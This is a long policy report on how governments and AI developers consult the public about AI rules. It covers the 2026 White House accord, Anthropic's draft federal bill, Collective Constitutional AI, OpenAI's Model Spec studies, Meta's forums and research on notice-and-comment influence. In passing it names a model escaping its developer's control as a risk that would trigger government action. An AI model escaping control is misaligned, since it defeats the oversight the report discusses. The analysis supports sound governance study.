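Understandings between the United States and China give outsiders the least opportunity to comment. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government announced this in its own account of the meeting. Negotiators need some secrecy, since a government that reveals what it will concede tends to end up conceding it. They could still ask for views on the general aims beforehand, but there was no public consultation in this case.

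### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is the clearest case of regulated companies writing their own rule. The idea came from a conversation at a state dinner between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Gold (2026) first reported the conversation in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with the president, which took place the week after the dinner. He sent round a draft before the meeting.

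Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organisations reported the same account and nobody seems to have disputed it. People outside the government therefore had input, but there is no sign that anyone asked civil society groups, independent researchers or the public before the signing. The signing followed a private lunch with executives, Johnson and cabinet officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

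Consultation might have made the text more precise. The text gives few details of how the promised controls and outside audits would work, as NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) observed, and it has no penalties or timetable. Someone with experience of financial audits could have asked who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone outside the company reads the report.

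Companies can make promises without asking anybody, and a voluntary promise is better than none. Microsoft and Amazon had people at the lunch and didn't sign. But the president signed this promise and called it "morally" binding. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it may also make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations later. If Congress or an agency does so, everyone else will be commenting on changes to a first draft the companies wrote.

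### Bills before Congress

Anthropic has written a bill and shared the draft privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill builds on a policy framework the company published in June 2026, so the main ideas were public even though the legal text wasn't. The framework would cover a company that trains very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

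Under the legal text, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. A critic who wanted a lower threshold, a longer list of dangers or a faster procedure would need to see the wording to argue for the change.

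Companies and campaign groups often draft bills for legislators, and these drafts have no legal force. Congress could hold hearings on Anthropic's draft bill, as California's legislature did on SB 53. But the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so Congress could replace provisions that went through public hearings with ones that began as a company's private draft. How serious a problem this is depends on how closely Congress examines the bill before passing it.

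None of the frontier AI bills in Congress has become law. Tam describes several bipartisan proposals with independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before deployment and powers to suspend dangerous systems. He doesn't list public consultation among the requirements, and Baker Botts mentions none in Anthropic's draft. Lawyers' summaries tend to focus on what their clients would have to do, so this is only weak evidence that the bills lack such a clause. A bill may not need one, because if it tells the Commerce Department to make binding regulations, the ordinary notice and comment procedure will usually apply. It matters more whether the bill exempts the department from that procedure, or lets it act through guidance and agreements, which agencies can often use without taking comments.

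### How common is consultation?

The World Internet Conference review from November 2026 gives a rough idea of practice across 24 countries. One of its 22 indicators, 6.4, covers public participation, risk communication and AI literacy in five parts. Part 6.4.1 records whether a country has held a public consultation on AI policy or legislation since 2024. Part 6.4.2 records whether officials have published a summary of the comments or explained how they handled them. The other three parts cover risk advisories, literacy programmes and complaints channels.

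The reviewers looked for official documents, answered yes or no for each part, and placed each country in one of five tiers, with S the highest and A next. Nine of the 24 countries, or nearly 40%, reached S or A on indicator 6.4, compared with 16 for setting and updating AI standards.

There are no separate totals for 6.4.1 and 6.4.2, but the tier rules imply some limits. A country needs a consultation to reach tier A, plus either a published response or a complaints channel that covers AI, so at least the nine countries in tiers A and S had consulted. Any country that had both consulted and published a response would be in one of those tiers, so at most nine had done both. The true number could be much lower, because some of the nine may have qualified through a complaints channel. The reviewers therefore did not find a consultation with a published response in at least 15 of the 24 countries.

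That figure is striking given how easy the test was. A country needed only one consultation on any AI policy in more than two and a half years, however short the comment period and whether or not it concerned frontier models. It could pass by consulting on an AI literacy plan, even if it then regulated frontier developers in secret.

The figure could also understate how common these arrangements are. The reviewers counted an arrangement as missing when they found no evidence of it in their listed sources, and they acknowledge that it might still exist. Official websites differ in how much they disclose and how easy they are to search. The sample isn't representative of the world, since the reviewers chose countries partly for the availability of public information. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income, and only Egypt, Ethiopia and India come from the lower-middle- and low-income groups. The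 reviewers warn against applying the results to other countries.

The table sets out the main cases. "Not known" means that no reliable public figure or document has come to light.

| Instrument | Consulted? | Window | Responses | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Yes, without a draft | February 6 to March 15, 2025 | 10,068 | Comments published, but no reply |
| US guidelines on agent security | Yes, without a draft | January 8 to March 9, 2026 | More than 930 | Summary of comments, May 2026 |
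| US export controls on model weights | Only after issue | 120 days from January 2025 | Not known | None; the bureau dropped the rule |
| California SB 53 | Through legislative hearings | No single window | Not known | None |
| Rules under New York's RAISE Act | Possible once there is a draft | Not set | None | None |
| UK AI white paper | Yes, on a full proposal | Twelve weeks in 2023 | More than 400 | Yes, February 2024 |
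| UK general AI bill | Not by October 2026 | None | None | None |
| UK guidance on AI agents | Mainly developers, deployers and experts | Six weeks to November 20, 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes, on a draft | About 30 days in 2023 | Not published | None |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Yes, on a draft | December 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026 | Not published | None |
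| South Korea's AI Basic Act decree | Yes, on a draft | November 12 to December 22, 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| India's AI governance guidelines | Yes, on an earlier report | January 6 to February 27, 2025 | Reportedly more than 2,500 | Not known |
| US executive orders, 2025 and 2026 | No open consultation; companies had input on the June 2026 order | None | None | None |
| US testing agreements with developers | No; officials and companies negotiated | None | None | None |
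| White House accord | No; executives and officials shaped it | None | None | None |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | No | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | No; the company shared it with members of Congress | None | None | None |

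## How do AI developers gather public input on their own rules?

Governments leave many details of AI rules to developers, and several developers have asked the public for help with some of them. Nearly all their questions have been about how a chatbot should behave. The public has had much less say in deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Two kinds of company rule

Behaviour rules cover what a model should do when someone uses it, such as how it handles a political argument or when it refuses a request. OpenAI publishes its behaviour rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Risk rules cover which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release, and which safeguards the developer must have in place first. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are mostly risk rules.

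OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the company's Preparedness Framework, which deals with the dangers of frontier capabilities, from the Model Spec, which deals with behaviour across a wide range of situations. OpenAI collects views on the Spec through feedback forms, published criticism and studies with members of the public, but it describes nothing similar for the Preparedness Framework. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

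The two kinds overlap a little. The Spec contains some hard rules that users can't override, such as the rule against helping someone make a bomb. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of public views on the Spec, the company is less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has least influence over the behaviour rules that matter most for safety.

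Anthropic's best-known experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), was similarly limited. It gathered principles for a chatbot and did not cover organisational or governance decisions. The researchers worried that people might wrongly present their method as suitable for those decisions too.

Developers have taken some outside input on their risk rules, mainly from specialists. Anthropic took the idea for its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, from the evaluation group now called METR. No leading developer appears to have published a draft safety framework for public comment.

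### From votes to a trained model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment in 2023. Its models are long out of date, but the experiment is still the best documented case of using public votes to train a model.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match by race because they depended on the company's demographic data. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

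Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, leaving 275 statements. They treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new constitution couldn't give the model a way to report anything. Excluding it was reasonable on technical grounds, but it meant participants could influence only what this kind of training can change.

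Polis then grouped people who had voted alike, and found two groups. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. If group A is twice as large as group B, 80% of all participants agree with the statement, but its score is still well below 0.723, the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution.

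*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, cautions that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces that problem only where the people who disagree show up as a separate group. People with an unusual need who are scattered across both groups get no extra weight. In this case, the majority happened to support one such need, and the final text told the model to be accessible to people with disabilities.

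To write the constitution, the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's standard constitution. They chose that number to make the two documents comparable and the training more likely to work, so the score threshold of 0.723 has no other justification. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

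The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard constitution, using the same data, settings and number of training steps. They used Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model generates pairs of answers, an AI judges which answer better fits a principle, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
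|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness in head-to-head ratings (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Closeness to Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

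The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the accessibility principle. Human raters also compared the models on harm, and the scores differed by 22 points, which was barely significant. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it's unclear which model did better.

In the last row of the table, the model trained on public input gave answers less like the public's own than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their politics. The same model was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

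The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. Only the constitution differed in training, so it probably caused the differences in behaviour. But the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

### What Anthropic did afterwards

The public constitution didn't replace the one Anthropic used for its commercial models. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

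In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic sought feedback on it from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but described no public process. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that the acknowledgements name fifteen external contributors, including two Catholic clergymen. Fifteen expert readers can probably improve a long argument more than 1,002 people voting on single sentences, but they can't show what the public would accept.

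Anthropic also hoped that an outside community would critique documents like its constitution. *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, written by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues for the Integrity Institute, offers such a critique and urges the company to define its ethical terms by reference to human rights law. Anthropic has no obligation to reply. According to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, the constitution's significance will depend partly on which outsiders may help shape it.

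### OpenAI's grants and its study of the Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave, and received nearly 1,000 applications. The winning teams worked separately and used different methods. The Meaning Alignment Institute, for example, asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should consider when it answers difficult personal questions, including one from a Christian girl unsure about having an abortion. OpenAI had said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. It reported on the projects in January 2024 and set up a research team to continue the work.

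Later work related more directly to OpenAI's actual rules. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), and the company reported on a more formal study that August.

For the August study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Without reading the Model Spec, each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

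OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the model had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have interpreted the Spec's vague wording to match popular views.

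The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted new wording and tested whether it made the AI judge agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and an AI model checked them against people's written reasons. The automated approach missed some nuances, including how people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

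AI analysis could also lose minority views. ECNL, a European organisation working on civil society law, warns that AI tools for sorting public submissions can merge unusual arguments into dominant themes and treat how often a point appears as a measure of its importance. It recommends letting participants trace how their contributions affected the result. OpenAI published the data but didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

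OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale.

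OpenAI had a good reason to be careful. Someone ranking answers to one prompt sees a useful piece of writing and has no reason to think about a campaign sending millions of personalised messages. But OpenAI chose this study design, and it could have told participants about the danger and asked them again.

A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI deferred the change because it needed more research and product work on safeguards. Less than two months later, the company announced that it would allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, Fortune). The participants had given OpenAI a reason to change the rule but had no control over whether or when it did.

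*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same people's work to study why they preferred some answers to others. Participants had rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and after cleaning, the dataset held about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some criteria conflicted, as with a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context.

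In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, the researchers tested whether these criteria predicted how people would rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The criteria predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with the group's combined ranking was about 75%. The scores can therefore show where a model differs from a crowd, but a developer relying on them would often get an individual's preference wrong. The researchers offer the dataset as a research tool and warn that the criteria are participants' views and not OpenAI's. They don't report any change to the Model Spec as a result.

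### Meta's forums and Anthropic's surveys

Meta has put more effort into discussion. It began in 2022 with forums on climate misinformation and on bullying in its virtual worlds, and then held three on AI.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for how generative AI deals with users |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How proactive and personalised AI agents should be |
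| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents, and where they are most valuable |

Meta designs the forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Polling firms help recruit a representative sample in each country, and Meta provides internet access or childcare where people need it. Participants study briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after, so the organisers can see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. Stanford FSI, the institute that houses the lab, calls this method Deliberative Polling.

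Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined the 2025 forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of complex medical and financial ones. They were more comfortable if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but preferred to tell the agent about it rather than have it guess from their location or language.

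A company could easily turn those last answers into default settings. Meta doesn't name any change that it or the other five companies made, though it notes that results can take time to affect decisions. Its one specific example of influence comes from the metaverse forum, which it credits with a direct role in adding mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool. That changed a product but didn't set a rule for an AI model.

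Anthropic's later exercises involved far more people but required less from each. In December 2025, its AI interviewer held conversations with almost 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* makes clear that the participants were Claude users, so people who avoid AI did not take part. Anthropic states that the findings help shape how it builds Claude, but does not name a rule that changed.

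Anthropic also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the other 85% may therefore be unimpressed by a company's invitation to help write its rules. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, but hasn't committed to changing any of its rules in response.

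### Who can say no

In all these exercises, the company or its research partners chose the subject and the company decided what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that this allows a firm to leave out whatever would most disrupt its business. They also doubt that consensus is always a good sign, because playing down dissent can hide who was excluded from the discussion.

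They would let outsiders challenge a company's decisions as well as invite them to advise. This would require organised groups with the resources to object, a separation of powers, and independent information about what the company's systems do. An organised group could then object to a rule in the Model Spec that OpenAI had never asked about, and someone other than OpenAI would judge the objection.

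There are decent arguments for letting the company make the final decision and reject particular proposals, as long as it gives its reasons. It's responsible for the product and has to obey the law everywhere it operates. Its staff may also know about risks that they can't safely publish, and a thousand people can be wrong about safety. But these arguments don't explain why the company should also choose all the questions the public is asked.

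OpenAI did better than many governments by publishing a list of proposals it had rejected, with reasons. The White House did not do this for its AI Action Plan. Still, nothing obliges OpenAI to hold another study or to give the next one more weight.

A company can also agree to be bound by public input, as Facebook once did. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the result if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed abolishing the votes. About 670,000 people voted on the proposal that December, nearly nine in ten against, but the threshold was around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. The turnout rule made the promise almost worthless, and the company could withdraw it anyway. A stronger version for AI might let an outside body set the agenda and require the company to adopt well-supported proposals unless it published its reasons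 for refusing. The company would probably need to put these commitments in a contract for them to survive a change of management.

### The proposed limits on AI progress

The same questions apply to the developers' latest ideas for risk rules. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

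Members of the public could say how much evidence of safety they would want before a lab passes a limit, and how long they would wait for a medical advance in exchange for less risk, though few could usefully comment on technical measures such as perplexity. Meta looks for forum topics that are important to society and involve hard trade-offs, and these questions clearly meet both criteria.

Anthropic's survey gives a rough idea of what people might think before hearing the arguments. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27% of respondents put slowing development for safety among their top choices, and 47% chose making AI companies legally liable for harm. They answered about a year before OpenAI's proposal and weren't shown a particular limit, so the results can't establish where a limit should be. A forum could present the arguments on both sides before asking people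 for their views, but it could affect the agreement only if it took place before the labs settled the terms.

### What human rights standards ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard on consultation by companies. Under these principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the harm they may cause or contribute to, acting on what they find, and reporting on it.

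Under Principle 18, a company should first identify and assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, using human rights expertise from inside or outside the firm. It should also consult meaningfully with groups it might affect and other relevant stakeholders, as appropriate to its size and the nature and context of its operations. According to the official commentary, companies should consult people directly and allow for language and other barriers. Where that isn't possible, they should consider alternatives such as consulting independent experts and civil society organisations.

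Developers have mostly sampled the general population or their own users, whereas Principle 18 focuses on the people who could be harmed. In one prompt from the data Hitzig and colleagues used, a fictional manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. A cross-section of the public can say how a chatbot should reply, but women who have faced discrimination at work may know more about how the reply could be misused. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, nearly everyone could be affected, so a developer would have to rely partly on representative panels and experts.

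*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, criticises consultation that gathers information without sharing power. Its main evidence comes from communities near data centres, which often report that companies consulted them but didn't listen. The institute judges engagement by whether it changes outcomes. This is a stricter standard than Principle 18, under which a company can consult properly, learn about a risk and still reject the remedy that residents prefer.

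In the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, last updated in 2023, governments similarly recommend that companies engage meaningfully with the people their activities may significantly affect, so that they can take those people's views into account. For an AI developer, this would mean asking those people about a rule before finalizing it and being open to changing it.

Neither the Guiding Principles nor the OECD Guidelines create an enforceable duty by themselves. The Guiding Principles give states a "duty" to protect human rights and companies only a "responsibility" to respect them, and they expressly create no new obligations in international law. The OECD Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but governments that adopt them must set up a National Contact Point to handle complaints. A campaign group could complain to the contact point that a developer ignored the people its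 model affects. The contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine the developer or order it to consult.

Legislatures can turn such standards into law. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires companies to consult affected people at some stages of due diligence, but it applies only to very large companies and won't take effect for them until 2029. No court has yet decided whether that duty would cover a developer's rules for releasing a model.

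## Who responds, and does it change the rules?

Developers who consult the public usually recruit a sample that resembles the population. Governments mostly post a notice, so the respondents select themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three government consultations on AI and concluded that policymakers were not really listening to the few people who answered.

### Australia, the United States and Colombia

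The three were Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI, the US Commerce Department's 2024 request about models with downloadable weights, and Colombia's 2024 consultation on a roadmap for ethical AI. For each one, Aaronson and Moreno asked how and when the government approached the public, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who took part, and whether it gave evidence of using what it heard.

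| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Responses | 510 (447 public) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Firms | 106 | 30 | 18 (whole private sector) |
| Universities and think tanks | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profits | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Trade associations | 30 | 9 | No separate count |
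| Government | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The Colombian column isn't comparable with the other two because Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor writing alone counted as academia there but might well have counted as an individual in the United States.

The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It publicised the request mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the Federal Register. Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders, but this is hard to check because 74% were individuals and a third of those were anonymous. Colombia's ministry gave people just over a week to comment and didn't attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments. Australia made the most effort. It published a discussion paper, allowed two months for comments and held twelve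 live events that drew about 550 participants.

The US agency noted in its final report that it had sought comments, but didn't show how they had influenced the report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers by email that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the roadmap doesn't identify any. Australia's interim response, published in January 2024, summarised the submissions and linked requests for specialised oversight to a new temporary expert group.

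Aaronson and Moreno rated all three governments the same on an extended version of the IAP2 spectrum. Each had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been "responsive". That seems harsh on Australia, which named something it did because of the submissions. Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the governments because less than 1% of the population responded. Hardly any consultation could pass that test, since 1% of Americans is more than three million people.

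The bigger limitation is that the study looks for published evidence that officials used the comments, and they can use a comment without saying so publicly. The US agency's July 2024 report advised against restricting open model weights for the time being, which is roughly what many commenters wanted. The commenters may have persuaded the agency, or it may have leaned that way already. Australia's reply has the opposite problem, because a government can credit the public with a decision it had already made. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to list what each respondent asked for and compare the list with the texts from before and after the consultation.

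### Whose comments change US rules

Researchers have studied whether comments change the rules in ordinary US rulemaking, where agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business comments influenced the content of the final rules, and that they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the comments.

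Earlier studies found little advantage for business, according to the review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), but later work has tended to support the idea. *Comments that Count* (2026), which analysed governance rules at the US securities regulator, found that letters from listed companies were more likely to be cited in the final rule and to lead to material changes the companies wanted. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are also especially responsive to coalitions of different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*.

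Businesses probably have an advantage partly because they send more of the detail agencies need. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* summarises a study of 90 federal rules on toxic substances by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters. Regulated firms filed the vast majority of the detailed comments, while groups representing the people the rules protected filed only a few general ones.

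Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Companies submitted the most, 709, but cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, trade associations and governments contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments. This doesn't show that AI companies have less influence. A developer describing its own training costs has nothing to cite, and trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited a lot of law.

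A commenter's chance of success also depends on the kind of change requested. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that requests to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, while requests for changes of substance did so significantly less often. Agencies can also respond to a comment without adopting it. Love's study of 854 rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

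Results from the largest dataset so far are somewhat more hopeful. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, then used AI models to match comments to agencies' replies and to changes in the rules. They could link about 18% of comments to a reply. Of those, agencies agreed with 25%, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the rest got an acknowledgement or an unclear answer.

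When an agency modified a provision, it took some wording directly from 10.8% of the matching comments and put the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. When it added a provision, it took wording from 26% and the substance of another 32%. These rates leave out comments on provisions that agencies didn't change, so they overstate a typical commenter's chances. But they probably reflect real influence in many cases, because agencies took wording from 74% of the comments they agreed with and only 2.6% of those they rejected.

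Studies of comments can't detect influence from before the comment period. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) examines off-the-record conversations before agencies publish a proposal, when lobbyists can shape the draft or keep a subject off the agenda. A company that succeeds at this stage has little to ask for later, so a researcher counting its successful comments would underestimate its power. Meetings also continue after the comment period. An earlier study, described in the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, found that rules discussed in meetings at the White House's regulatory review office were 29% more likely to change than other rules. But lobbyists may have picked the rules that were most likely to change anyway.

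### What became of the AI Action Plan comments

Outsiders have attempted a similar comparison for AI policy using the 10,068 published responses about the AI Action Plan. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, about 93% came from individuals, and about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. Another 721 came from organisations.

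The plan contains nothing on copyright. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by a privacy professionals' association, compared the final text with 755 submissions from organisations. Many had asked for AI education, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry, and the plan includes all of these. Many also wanted a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, but the plan includes neither. The campaign against "woke AI" is prominent in the plan, though few organisations had asked for it.

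Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar result using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals had written more about AI's effects on life, and the plan reflected their concerns less.

The plan's priorities resemble industry's, but the resemblance is weak evidence that industry's comments caused them. President Trump had declared an energy emergency and promoted a huge data-centre project in January 2025, before the request opened, and would probably have supported data centres even if nobody had commented. Topic modelling also distinguishes positions poorly, since two people can write about export controls but want opposite things.

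Industry didn't agree on everything either. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) found that Google and Meta wanted federal rules to override state AI laws, and the plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funding. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but the plan didn't require it. The companies that got what they wanted had made requests that fitted the administration's existing policy.

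### Mass campaigns and comments written by AI

The copyright comments were numerous and mostly short, and large numbers of comments have rarely changed a US rule by themselves. The extreme case is the 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It drew almost 22 million comments by the deadline, and about 6% of them were unique, according to *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure. Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns from their analysis because earlier research had found that such campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules.

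A large number of comments may still get an agency to discuss a subject. In a dissertation on public pressure campaigns, Judge-Lord found that agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice when more people raised it. If the proposal already discussed environmental justice, rules with more comments were less likely to change, perhaps because the agency had expected the scrutiny and settled its position.

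AI makes comment campaigns cheaper and harder to recognise. *Tax Regulations* (2026), from GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that AI can write a slightly different comment for each person, making near-duplicates hard to find. The IRS, the US tax authority, sometimes receives tens of thousands of comments on a proposal but had no policy on those written with AI, and GAO recommended that it adopt one. H.R. 9643, a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would give every agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

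One such campaign may already have affected a decision. In 2025 Southern California's air quality agency proposed a rule to move households away from gas appliances. Its board rejected the rule after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments from an AI-powered platform, according to the Los Angeles Times story *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The agency doubted that the comments were authentic, and its own executive director received an email thanking him for opposing the rule, according to the Fast Company article *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote, and the board also heard from opponents by other means.

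Using a chatbot to tidy up a letter is ordinary participation, but a campaign that sends letters in the names of people who never agreed to them is committing fraud. Software can't reliably tell the two apart from the prose, since the same model may have written both letters. An agency could contact a sample of the named senders. It could also give little weight to the number of letters and judge each argument once, which removes most of the incentive to fake mass support.

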